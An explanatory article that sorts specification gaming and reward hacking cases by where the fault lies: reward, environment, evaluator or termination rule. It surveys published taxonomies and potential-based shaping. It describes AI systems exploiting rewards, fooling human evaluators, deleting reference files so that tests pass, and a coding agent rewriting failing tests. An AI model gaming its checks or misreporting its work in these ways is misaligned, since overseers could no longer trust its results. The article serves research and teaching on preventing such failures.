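# Classifying Specification Gaming Cases by Their Underlying Mechanism

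## What specification gaming is and where a task can go wrong

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome that its author wanted. Researchers use the term mostly in machine learning, where engineers usually define a score and have a learning algorithm search for behaviour that makes it high, rather than programming the behaviour step by step. Sometimes the algorithm finds behaviour that scores very well but does nothing the engineer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a student who gets a good mark on a homework assignment by copying the answers, without learning the material.

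A behaviour has to meet both halves of the definition. A robot that drops the cup it should be carrying is not gaming its specification, because its score is low too. A strange solution that delivers the intended outcome is not gaming either. The usual example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the exploits on a single spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to separate them. This is a weakness in the definition. Often nobody wrote down what the designer wanted, and the only way to settle a borderline case is to ask the designer.

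Whether gaming is a problem depends on what the score is for. A researcher who uses an Atari game to compare learning algorithms only wants to know how high each one can score, so it doesn't matter if an algorithm uses a loophole. It matters a great deal to someone who wants a robot to do a job, because the robot could score well without doing it.

Many authors call specification gaming "reward hacking". Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the two names as synonyms in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. Other papers use the terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates the two but then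 lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

### The arm that flipped the brick

In one of the best-documented cases, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) set out to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, as described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds of simulated time.

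The simplest reward they tried was 1 whenever the first brick sat on the second and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing when both bricks started on the table. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, which almost never stacks a brick, and the algorithm can't improve when the score is always zero. So the team added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In one published version, the arm gets 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

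To reward grasping, Popov and colleagues had to express it as a number. Their published test checks whether the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, because they reasoned that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. An earlier version, tried while they were still designing the rewards, used what they call "the wrong reference point on the brick", and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

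Krakovna and colleagues explain that the task was to stack a red brick on a blue one, and that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. When the red brick rests on the blue one, its bottom face is one brick's height above the table. If the bricks are the same size, that face is at the same height when the red brick lies upside down on the table. The two outcomes therefore earn practically the same reward, but flipping the brick is simple, while stacking it requires a grasp, a lift and a precise alignment.

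The two accounts differ on what the reward was for. Krakovna and colleagues present the height of the bottom face as the reward for the stacking task, and use the case to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome. Popov and colleagues describe a faulty reward for grasping, which makes it an error in the shaping. Their account is better evidence because they ran the experiment. On either account, the arm did what the formula rewarded, and the fault lies in the formula.

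Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. The published stacking test instead compares a point near the centre of the first brick with a target point just above the second, and flipping a brick in place hardly changes the height of its centre. Nothing was wrong with the learning algorithm. Once Popov and colleagues had worked out the rewards and the starting positions, their trained arms stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts.

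### The reinforcement learning loop

The arm learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. In the standard picture, an agent (the program that learns) interacts in a loop with an environment (everything the agent acts on). For the Lego arm, the environment was a physics simulation containing the arm, the table and the bricks.

Time is divided into steps, here of 50 milliseconds each. The environment's state at each step is where everything is and how fast it is moving. The agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, distinguishes the state from the observation and notes that researchers often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state. The Lego arm's observation contained the angles and speeds of its joints, the position and orientation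 of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet.

The agent uses the observation to pick an action, here nine velocities, one for each joint of the arm and fingers. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training is meant to improve it. After each action, the environment moves to a new state (the transition), the agent receives a single number as its reward, and the next step begins. After 150 steps the episode ends and the simulation resets with the arm in a new random position.

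The algorithm does not try to make the reward large at any one step. It tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode, 150 for the arm. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now; with $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for almost nothing. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Since starting positions vary and transitions can involve chance, the algorithm maximises the expected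 return, which is the average of $G$ over the episodes that a policy produces.

This formula has no term for what the designer wants, which is one brick on top of another. That goal enters the formula only to the extent that $r_t$ tracks it, which is why researchers call this kind of reward a proxy.

The formula also accounts for another failure that Popov and colleagues found, in which some arms grasped the brick but never stacked it. An arm earned the grasping reward at every step while it held the brick. To stack the brick, it had to go through a stretch where it earned neither the grasping reward nor the stacking reward, so it learned to avoid that stretch.

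An exploit also need not be the behaviour with the highest available reward. On the published values, and ignoring the discount, an arm that only passed the grasp test could collect at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 in an episode, while Popov and colleagues report that arms with an average return above 100 stack reliably. If the values were similar when the arm flipped its brick, stacking would have brought far more reward than flipping. The flip was much easier to find by chance. Learning can get stuck at such a point. In the published experiments, arms that were rewarded for reaching, grasping and stacking, but had no guidance on the way from the grasp to the stack, did not progress beyond grasping.

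### The same thing in artificial evolution

Some of the older cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which need no reward at each step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the method to horse breeding. The program keeps a population of candidates, such as robot controllers, body shapes or pieces of code. It tests each candidate and scores it with a fitness function. It then breeds the next generation from the high scorers, with small random changes, and repeats. For a legged robot that should learn to walk, an obvious fitness function is the distance it covers before it falls.

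The candidate corresponds to the policy, the trial to the episode, and the fitness to the return. One practical difference is that a fitness function usually scores the whole trial, so the program may have no record of which moment produced the score, and the experimenter often has to watch the candidate move to find out what went wrong.

### Four places where a fault can sit

Before training, a designer chooses the reward formula, the environment, the observations, the evaluator that produces the score, and the rules for starting and ending an episode. Together these make up the task specification, a phrase Krakovna and colleagues use in a similarly broad sense. There are four places around the loop to look for a fault.

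The reward formula itself can be wrong. The simulation behaves as it should and every measurement is accurate, but the formula rewards something other than the task. The Lego flip is one example. Another is the boat in the racing game CoastRunners that went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

The environment can allow something the designer thought was impossible. This is a fault in the transition step of the loop, where an action leads to a state it should not lead to, and the agent is rewarded for that state even though the reward itself is reasonable. In the 1990s, the researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual swimmers that twitched small body parts to gain speed from errors in the physics simulator.

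The reward often depends on an evaluator, which may be a person, a sensor, a program or another model, that observes the agent's behaviour and scores it. Like the agent, the evaluator may have access to only part of the state, and behaviour that changes what it observes can raise the score without completing the task. For example, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person watching thought it was grasping the object.

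The termination rule fixes $T$ by setting when an episode ends or resets. It includes time limits and the window in which behaviour counts towards the score. The return sums over only those steps, so changing the window can change which behaviour scores highest. Sims measured the average speed of his land creatures over ten seconds, and they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

### Why sort by mechanism

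The most immediate reason to ask where a fault lies is to find the right repair. Sims's swimmers and his falling creatures both scored highly for speed without really swimming or walking, but they needed different repairs. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims dealt with the falling by giving each creature time to topple and settle before scoring its motion, while the swimmers' twitching required a patch to the simulator. Delaying the scoring would not have fixed the twitching, because a creature can keep twitching after scoring starts. Better physics would not have prevented the falling either, since tall things do fall over.

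Dharna and colleagues make the same point with a coarser division. The designer generally has to revise what earns reward when the reward is flawed, and usually has to fix bugs or enforce previously unstated limits when the environment is too loose. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment jointly define the task. For example, the CoastRunners boat could circle forever only because the targets reappear after it hits them, and Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different race course would probably not have produced the circling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also arranges its material by "locus of exploitation".

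Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, but read individually, these are mostly odd anecdotes. Sorting them by mechanism also makes it possible to count how often each mechanism occurs. Among the mistakes that someone noticed and recorded, the counts can indicate which kinds designers make most often, and so where checking is worth the time.

Prediction is the most ambitious use and has the least evidence behind it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out that researchers largely catalogue cases after the fact. Knowing the mechanism at least gives a designer something to look for beforehand. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy shields and learned to let the shields regenerate so they could damage them again. After the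 researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. A designer who saw the shield trick as a quirk of StarCraft would have had no reason to expect this, but one who classified it as a fault in the reward could have checked the environment, the evaluator and the termination rule before training again.

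## How published taxonomies divide the cases

Since 2016 researchers have published several schemes for sorting cases of specification gaming, and hardly any two use the same categories. Much of the difference arises because the researchers asked different questions. Some asked what conditions make a loophole likely, some which part of the system contains it, and some how a score statistically diverges from a goal. All three questions apply to any single exploit, so two schemes can label it differently without contradicting each other.

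### Sorting by cause

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives six causes of reward hacking and illustrates some of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Amodei and colleagues call one cause "partially observed goals". Suppose a designer wants a clean office, but the robot sees the office only through its camera. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by covering the camera. In theory, there is always a reward function based only on the robot's observations and actions that is equivalent to the true objective. They point out that this function often involves complicated long-term dependencies, which make it too hard to use in practice.

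"Complicated systems" cause specification gaming for the same reason that longer programs have more bugs. The more complex the agent and the more strategies it has, the more likely it is that some strategy earns the reward in an unintended way. "Abstract rewards" refer to concepts that a neural network has to learn from examples, and such a network can give absurdly high scores to unusual inputs.

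Under "Goodhart's law", the designer picks a measure that normally correlates with success, but the correlation breaks when the agent optimizes the measure strongly. An office robot that does more cleaning normally uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. In a "feedback loop", part of the score amplifies itself. An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes those ads more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks leads to permanent dominance. The last cause, "environmental embedding", is that some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough control over its environment could interfere with that device. Researchers often call such interference wireheading.

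These categories overlap. Amodei and colleagues describe feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, and the robot that closes its eyes is another example of that law, since it breaks the usual connection between visible mess and real mess. The overlap hardly weakens their argument that reward hacking has general causes researchers can study, and isn't just a matter of individual designers being careless. But it makes the list less useful to an engineer who wants to file a particular exploit under one heading.

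Krakovna and colleagues also organise their 2020 article by cause, but their causes are closer to the designer's decisions. They discuss poorly designed reward shaping, a badly specified final outcome, and a learned reward that is inaccurate because an agent fooled the people giving feedback or the learned model generalised badly. They then add simulator bugs and reward tampering.

A simulated robot that should have learned to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was not the bug but a false assumption about the simulator's physics, which the designer probably made without noticing. A system that directs real traffic could fail in the same way if its designer assumed that the road network's software had no security holes.

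They also attribute tampering to a false assumption, that the agent can't affect its own task specification. Suppose the traffic system earns reward when its users are satisfied. It could give them good directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging them changes the preferences the system was supposed to serve.

At the end of the article, Krakovna and colleagues summarize the problem as three challenges: capturing the task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing tampering. The first two correspond fairly well to faults in the reward and faults in the environment. Faults in the evaluator fall under the first challenge when an agent fools a human judge, and under the third when it changes what the judge wants.

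### Sorting by where the fault lies

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in artificial evolution for anecdotes and received 90 submissions. They selected 32 anecdotes to publish and "roughly clustered" them into four categories, two of which contain specification gaming. In "misspecified fitness functions", the experimenter's score measures something other than what the experimenter intended. In "unintended debugging", evolution finds and exploits an unknown bug in software or hardware.

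Of the other two categories, "exceeded experimenter expectations" covers legitimate evolved solutions that nobody had thought of. For example, researchers evolved digital organisms to follow a nutrient trail but gave them no way to sense where it ended. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. "Convergence with biology" covers solutions that resemble those in nature, such as a soft robot that crawled like an inchworm using opposing groups of muscles. Only the first two categories involve a fault in the task, so anyone who counts all 32 anecdotes as specification gaming will overcount.

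Lehman and colleagues have no separate category for evaluator faults, and their broad category of misspecified fitness functions includes at least one. It occurred in an experiment with GenProg, a program that repairs buggy code by evolving candidate patches and testing them. The test scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test was written in such a way that it then gave every candidate a perfect score. Rewarding a match with the correct output was sensible, but the program that made the comparison was faulty.

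Dharna and colleagues draw much the same split between flawed rewards and loose environments. These are two of their five categories, which they describe as "somewhat overlapping". Two others cover superhuman performance and scientific discovery. The fifth covers foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of internet data. This category is defined by the kind of system, so it overlaps with the others. For example, a language model that games its training signal belongs in both this category and the flawed-reward one.

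*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training one model on a user's feedback to learn what the user wants, then using that model's scores as the reward for an agent. The paper instead divides reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the process that computes the reward runs as built but gives high reward to the wrong behaviour, and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with that process.

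Leike and colleagues illustrate gaming with agents trained on Atari games. Researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on its scores. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. For tampering, Leike and colleagues list four things an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model uses, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward. They admit that existing examples are "somewhat contrived". In one, the game Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score.

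The division is useful because the two problems need different fixes. A more accurate reward model can stop gaming, but it can't stop an agent from bypassing the model. That requires more secure software and hardware. However, the division has no separate category for simulator bugs. Leike and colleagues cite the evolution anecdotes as examples of reward gaming without distinguishing those that depend on a bug.

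Gaming is also hard to distinguish from tampering when the agent can affect the reward model's observation. Leike and colleagues count it as gaming if an agent arranges objects so that the reward model evaluates the scene incorrectly, because the agent has found an input on which the model is wrong. They count it as tampering if the agent interferes with the observation itself. When the observation comes from a camera pointed at the scene, the same movement could fit either description.

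### Four levels for language models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* divides its "locus of exploitation" into four levels. The survey bases them on what it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, such as truth, tone and safety. If $z$ stands for all these features, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, then the evaluator's score is

$$e(x,y) = C(z; x, y)$$

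where $C$ compresses everything in $z$ into one number. Compression loses information, so very different answers can receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may look equally good to a weak evaluator, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that go along with high scores. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, the model learns to pad. At the representation level, it skips the work and produces something the evaluator can't tell from the real thing, for example by guessing the right answer and inventing the reasoning behind it. At the evaluator level, it exploits the judge's weaknesses, for example by using phrasing that gets another language model to approve a bad answer. At the environment level, it alters the tests, logs, tools or cameras used to check its work. For example, a coding agent may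 rewrite a test that it can't get its program to pass.

The survey uses "environment" to mean the evaluation apparatus, which is misleading for readers from robotics. Its environment level therefore largely contains what Leike and colleagues call tampering. Sims's swimmers did not tamper with the scoring, and they fit none of the four levels well. This is understandable in a survey of large models that focuses mostly on written answers, but it means the scheme can't be applied to the older cases unchanged.

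The levels also overlap somewhat. The survey lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, at the feature level, but then distinguishes a surface form from a deeper one at the representation level. In the surface form the model inserts phrases of agreement, while in the deeper form it builds arguments around the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against them.

The survey also presents the levels as an order that models move up as they become more capable. The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for the levels. GenProg had no model of its evaluator and could not plan, yet one of its candidates deleted the files it was supposed to match, which is an environment-level exploit by the survey's definition. More capable systems can probably find such exploits deliberately and more often, but a simple search can find one by chance if it can modify the files.

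### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Any proxy reward is a measure that has become a target, so Goodhart's law covers specification gaming in general. The law doesn't explain why the regularity collapses, which can happen in more than one way.

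Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can only observe a metric $M$. The regulator accepts states of the world in which $M$ is at least some threshold $c$, and raising $c$ puts more pressure on the metric. For an engineer training an agent, $M$ is the proxy reward and $G$ is the intended objective.

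The regressional variant needs nothing more than noise. Suppose

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random error. States with a very high $M$ tend to have a high $G$, but they also tend to have had a lucky error. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then the average value of the goal at a given metric value $m$ is

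$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m$$

If true value and noise have equal variances, a state that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 is noise. The regulator gets less value than the score, but still does better by choosing higher scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this variant the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are right, since discounting corrects the regulator's expectations but doesn't remove the noise from the selection.

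The reassuring part of this depends on the error being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation with different kinds of error and shows that Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normal. But if the error follows a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, then the score $M$ and the goal $G$ are negatively correlated among the top values of $M$. Past some point, a higher score then tends to mean a worse outcome. An engineer who has seen only ordinary scores may not know which kind of error the proxy has.

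In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the range that someone has observed and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the first, the designer's model was too simple. Say the true relationship is $G = M - M^2/100$. For values of $M$ up to 5, the second term never exceeds 0.25, so a designer with data from that range could reasonably conclude that $G$ equals $M$. In fact $G$ reaches its maximum of 25 when $M$ is 50, and falls back to zero when $M$ is 100. In the second form, a different rule takes over beyond some boundary:

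$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit and read too low above it. Data from below the boundary $a$ would not reveal this error, however carefully it was analysed. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes better at optimising.

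The causal variant arises when a regulator acts on the world instead of just selecting from it. A teacher who changes a pupil's grade raises the metric without changing what the pupil has learned. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. A regulator can also weaken the connection between the metric and the goal by acting on a common cause of both or on an intermediate step between them.

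*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a policy trained on those scores then writes longer answers that are no better. The paper adds that in its experiments, a causal effect would look much like a regressional one. An engineer may therefore be unable to identify the variant from a graph of rising proxy scores and disappointing results.

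The adversarial variant needs a second actor with a goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is a story about colonial India, which they treat as possibly untrue. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. In their notation, the reward changes the agent's goal from $G_{A_0}$ to

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

where $M_R$ is the regulator's metric. The breeders didn't need to wish the authorities any harm. They only needed to care about the reward and have a way of raising the metric that the authorities had overlooked.

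This formula makes the variants hard to use for sorting specification gaming cases. A reinforcement learning agent starts with no goal, so $G_{A_0}$ is zero and its whole goal is the metric. Every exploit it finds is then adversarial if the agent counts as a separate actor, but extremal or causal if it counts as a tool that the designer uses to search for high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* counts a case as adversarial only if the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do this.

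### What the variants leave out

If the agent counts as a tool, the CoastRunners boat is an extremal case. In ordinary racing, a boat that hits more targets is probably getting further round the course, but this is not true of a boat that circles. Sims's swimmers are also extremal, because the simulator's arithmetic worked for typical motion and broke down for fast twitching. His land creatures are too, because average speed is a fair measure of walking until a body is tall enough to score by falling. These three failures have the same statistical form, but the faults were in the reward, the environment and the scoring window respectively, so classifying all three as extremal does not show which of these to change in each case.

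The variants do separate some evaluator faults from the rest. The hovering robot hand, for example, is a case of metric manipulation because it changed what the judge saw without affecting whether the hand held anything.

Some AI safety researchers have tried to connect the variants with specification problems more systematically by splitting the path from wish to behaviour into steps. The designer has a wish, chooses a formal language to express it, writes a particular reward in that language, and turns it into running code. If the language is too poor to express the wish exactly, even the best available reward only approximates it, and the loss is regressional. If the designer then writes a reward that fails at the extremes, the loss is extremal, as with the boat, where finishing the race was only a local peak in the reward and circling was a higher one. If the agent exploits the running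 code to change its reward, the loss is causal.

The mapping is weakest at the first two steps, because a poor choice of language can also produce a reward that fails systematically at the extremes, so regressional and extremal losses don't divide cleanly between them. Adversarial effects have no step of their own, since an adversary can exploit a gap anywhere along the path. The mapping also restricts specification gaming to the extremal step and treats tampering as separate, whereas Krakovna and colleagues include tampering. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, suggests sorting the collected examples directly into the four variants. If the CoastRunners boat and Sims's creatures are typical, a large share would be extremal.

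### The schemes compared

The table shows which of the four fault locations have their own category in each scheme. "Partly" means that a category covers only some of the faults at that location or mixes them with other faults.

| Scheme | Divides by | Do categories exclude one another? | Reward | Environment | Evaluator | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Cause | No; feedback loops fall under Goodhart's law | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
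| Lehman and colleagues | Faulty score or faulty code and hardware | Only roughly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leike and colleagues | Whether the agent interferes with the reward process | In principle; unclear for observations | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Statistical failure | No; variants often occur together | No | No | No | No |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Cause | They make no such claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
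| Dharna and colleagues | Faulty reward or loose environment, plus kind of system | No; "somewhat overlapping" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | Locus of exploitation | No; sycophancy spans two levels | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Krakovna and colleagues' taxonomy comes closest to the fourfold division by place. It splits faulty rewards into two categories and divides evaluator faults between learned rewards and tampering, but every exploit that involves a reward, a simulator or a judge fits one of its categories.

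No scheme has a category for termination rules. Lehman and colleagues put Sims's falling creatures under misspecified fitness functions. This makes sense in artificial evolution, where the length of the trial is usually part of the fitness calculation. Krakovna and colleagues define the task specification broadly enough to include the rules for ending an episode, but the only parts they name are the reward, the training environment and auxiliary rewards.

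The argument for leaving out termination as a separate category is mathematical. Starting the scoring two seconds late is equivalent to using a reward that is zero for the first two seconds, so an engineer can always rewrite a change in the scoring window as a change in the reward. The argument for including it is practical. Sims kept measuring speed and changed only when the measuring began. An engineer who thinks of the fault as a bad reward will look for something better than speed to measure, and may never consider changing when the measuring begins.

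### Where specification gaming stops

A system can do harm without gaming its specification. Amodei and colleagues treat negative side effects and reward hacking as separate problems, although they trace both to a wrong objective function. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room has still delivered the box, but its designer forgot to include vases in the objective. In reward hacking, the system gets a high score by doing something that defeats the purpose of the task.

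The boundary with misgeneralisation, in which a system trains successfully and then goes wrong in new situations, causes more confusion. A quiz by Krakovna in *AGI safety course workbook*, a set of Google DeepMind teaching slides by Shah and Krakovna, separates three kinds of failure with two questions. The first question is whether the training data, which in reinforcement learning include the rewards the agent received, were incorrect. The second is whether the system acts competently towards a goal. For specification gaming, the answer to both is yes. In both kinds of misgeneralisation, the data were correct. The system competently pursues a wrong goal in goal misgeneralisation, and doesn't competently pursue any goal in capability misgeneralisation.

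A robot that should carry cups to the sink can fail in all three ways. If its designer rewards it for getting cups off the table, it may sweep them onto the floor, which is specification gaming. If the designer correctly rewards it for putting cups in the sink, but the sink is under the window in every training kitchen, the robot may carry the cups carefully to the window in a new kitchen and leave them there. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the rewards were correct but fitted two goals equally well, and the robot learned the wrong one. If it heads for the sink in the new kitchen but drops the cups because the floor is slippery, its capability has failed to generalise.

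The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. The robot that sweeps cups onto the floor needs a different reward, while the robot that goes to the window already has the right reward and needs to train in kitchens with the sink in different places.

The quiz leaves students to classify four examples, two of which are fairly clear. In the Atari game Q*bert, an evolved agent baited an enemy into following it off a cliff, gained enough points for an extra life, and repeated this endlessly. The game's score rewarded the loop during training, and the agent carried it out competently, so this is specification gaming, like the case of the Lego arm that flipped its brick. When the language model GPT-3 fails to repeat an unusual string of characters and returns something else, it is hard to identify any goal it is competently pursuing, which suggests capability misgeneralisation.

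The remaining example is harder to classify. A user asks InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, how to break into a neighbour's house, and it gives detailed instructions. If the people who rated its answers during training approved of such replies, the training data were wrong and this is specification gaming. If they never saw such a request, the model may have learned to be helpful without learning when to refuse, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Shah and Krakovna allow the answer "it depends", and classifying this case would require checking the training data as well as the transcript.

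A system with a learned reward model can show both misgeneralisation and specification gaming. If the reward model was trained on accurate human feedback but scores unfamiliar behaviour too highly, it has misgeneralised. An agent trained on those scores receives incorrect rewards, and it is gaming its specification when it learns to exploit them. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly list poor generalisation of a reward model among the causes of specification gaming.

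*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists goal misgeneralisation among the names "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking. That is reasonable for a survey of everything that can go wrong when developers train on a proxy. But a classification by which part of the task is at fault would then include cases like the robot at the window, where the reward formula, the simulator, the evaluator and the termination rule could all be correct.

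## Misdesigned rewards

The robot that carries its cups to the window learned from a correct reward. In the cases below, the reward formula itself is wrong.

A reward can be misdesigned in three ways. A bonus for intermediate steps can change which behaviour scores best. A formula can describe the outcome so loosely that a useless result satisfies it. And a measure that correlates with success in ordinary behaviour can stop doing so once an algorithm optimises it strongly. These categories overlap, since a bonus is itself a kind of proxy, but an engineer would look for different signs of each: a loop that earns reward repeatedly, a worthless result that satisfies the formula, or a score that keeps rising while the real results get worse.

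### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but players also get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, as was conventional for such games, and assumed it would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Dharna and colleagues quote the team's report that the boat scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

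A bonus for items along a path seems a reasonable way to get an agent to follow the path, unless the items reappear and the agent can collect them again for more reward.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points, but the shields of one of the game's races, the Protoss, regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units, let their shields recover, and then damaged the shields again.

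The same thing happened when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. At first, each move closer to the goal earned a bonus, but moves away from it carried no penalty, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the bonus while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

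Klassen reduces the problem to a line of positions with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will earn more than one that goes to the goal.

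### Potential-based shaping

The obvious remedy is to charge for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

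$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its other rewards. Suppose an episode starts in state $s_0$ and step $t$ leads to state $s_t$. The bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Nearly all the terms in the sum cancel. Step 1 adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which step 2 subtracts, and step 2 adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which step 3 subtracts. This is called a telescoping sum, and only the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ and the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remain. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the final term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. If the task stops at a definite end state, the designer can make the final term zero by giving that state a potential of zero. In both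 cases the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

The table compares two bonus schemes for a circular course with checkpoints A, B and C and no discounting. One gives a flat bonus of 1 for reaching each checkpoint, and the other calculates the bonuses from potentials of 0, 1 and 2 at A, B and C.

| Move | Flat bonus | Potential difference |
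|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| B to C | 1 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| C back to A | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Whole lap | 3 | 0 |

A hundred laps earn a total of 300 with the flat bonus and zero with potentials. The total with potentials is still zero under discounting. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the three bonuses are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and discounting the second and third by the usual factors gives 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0.

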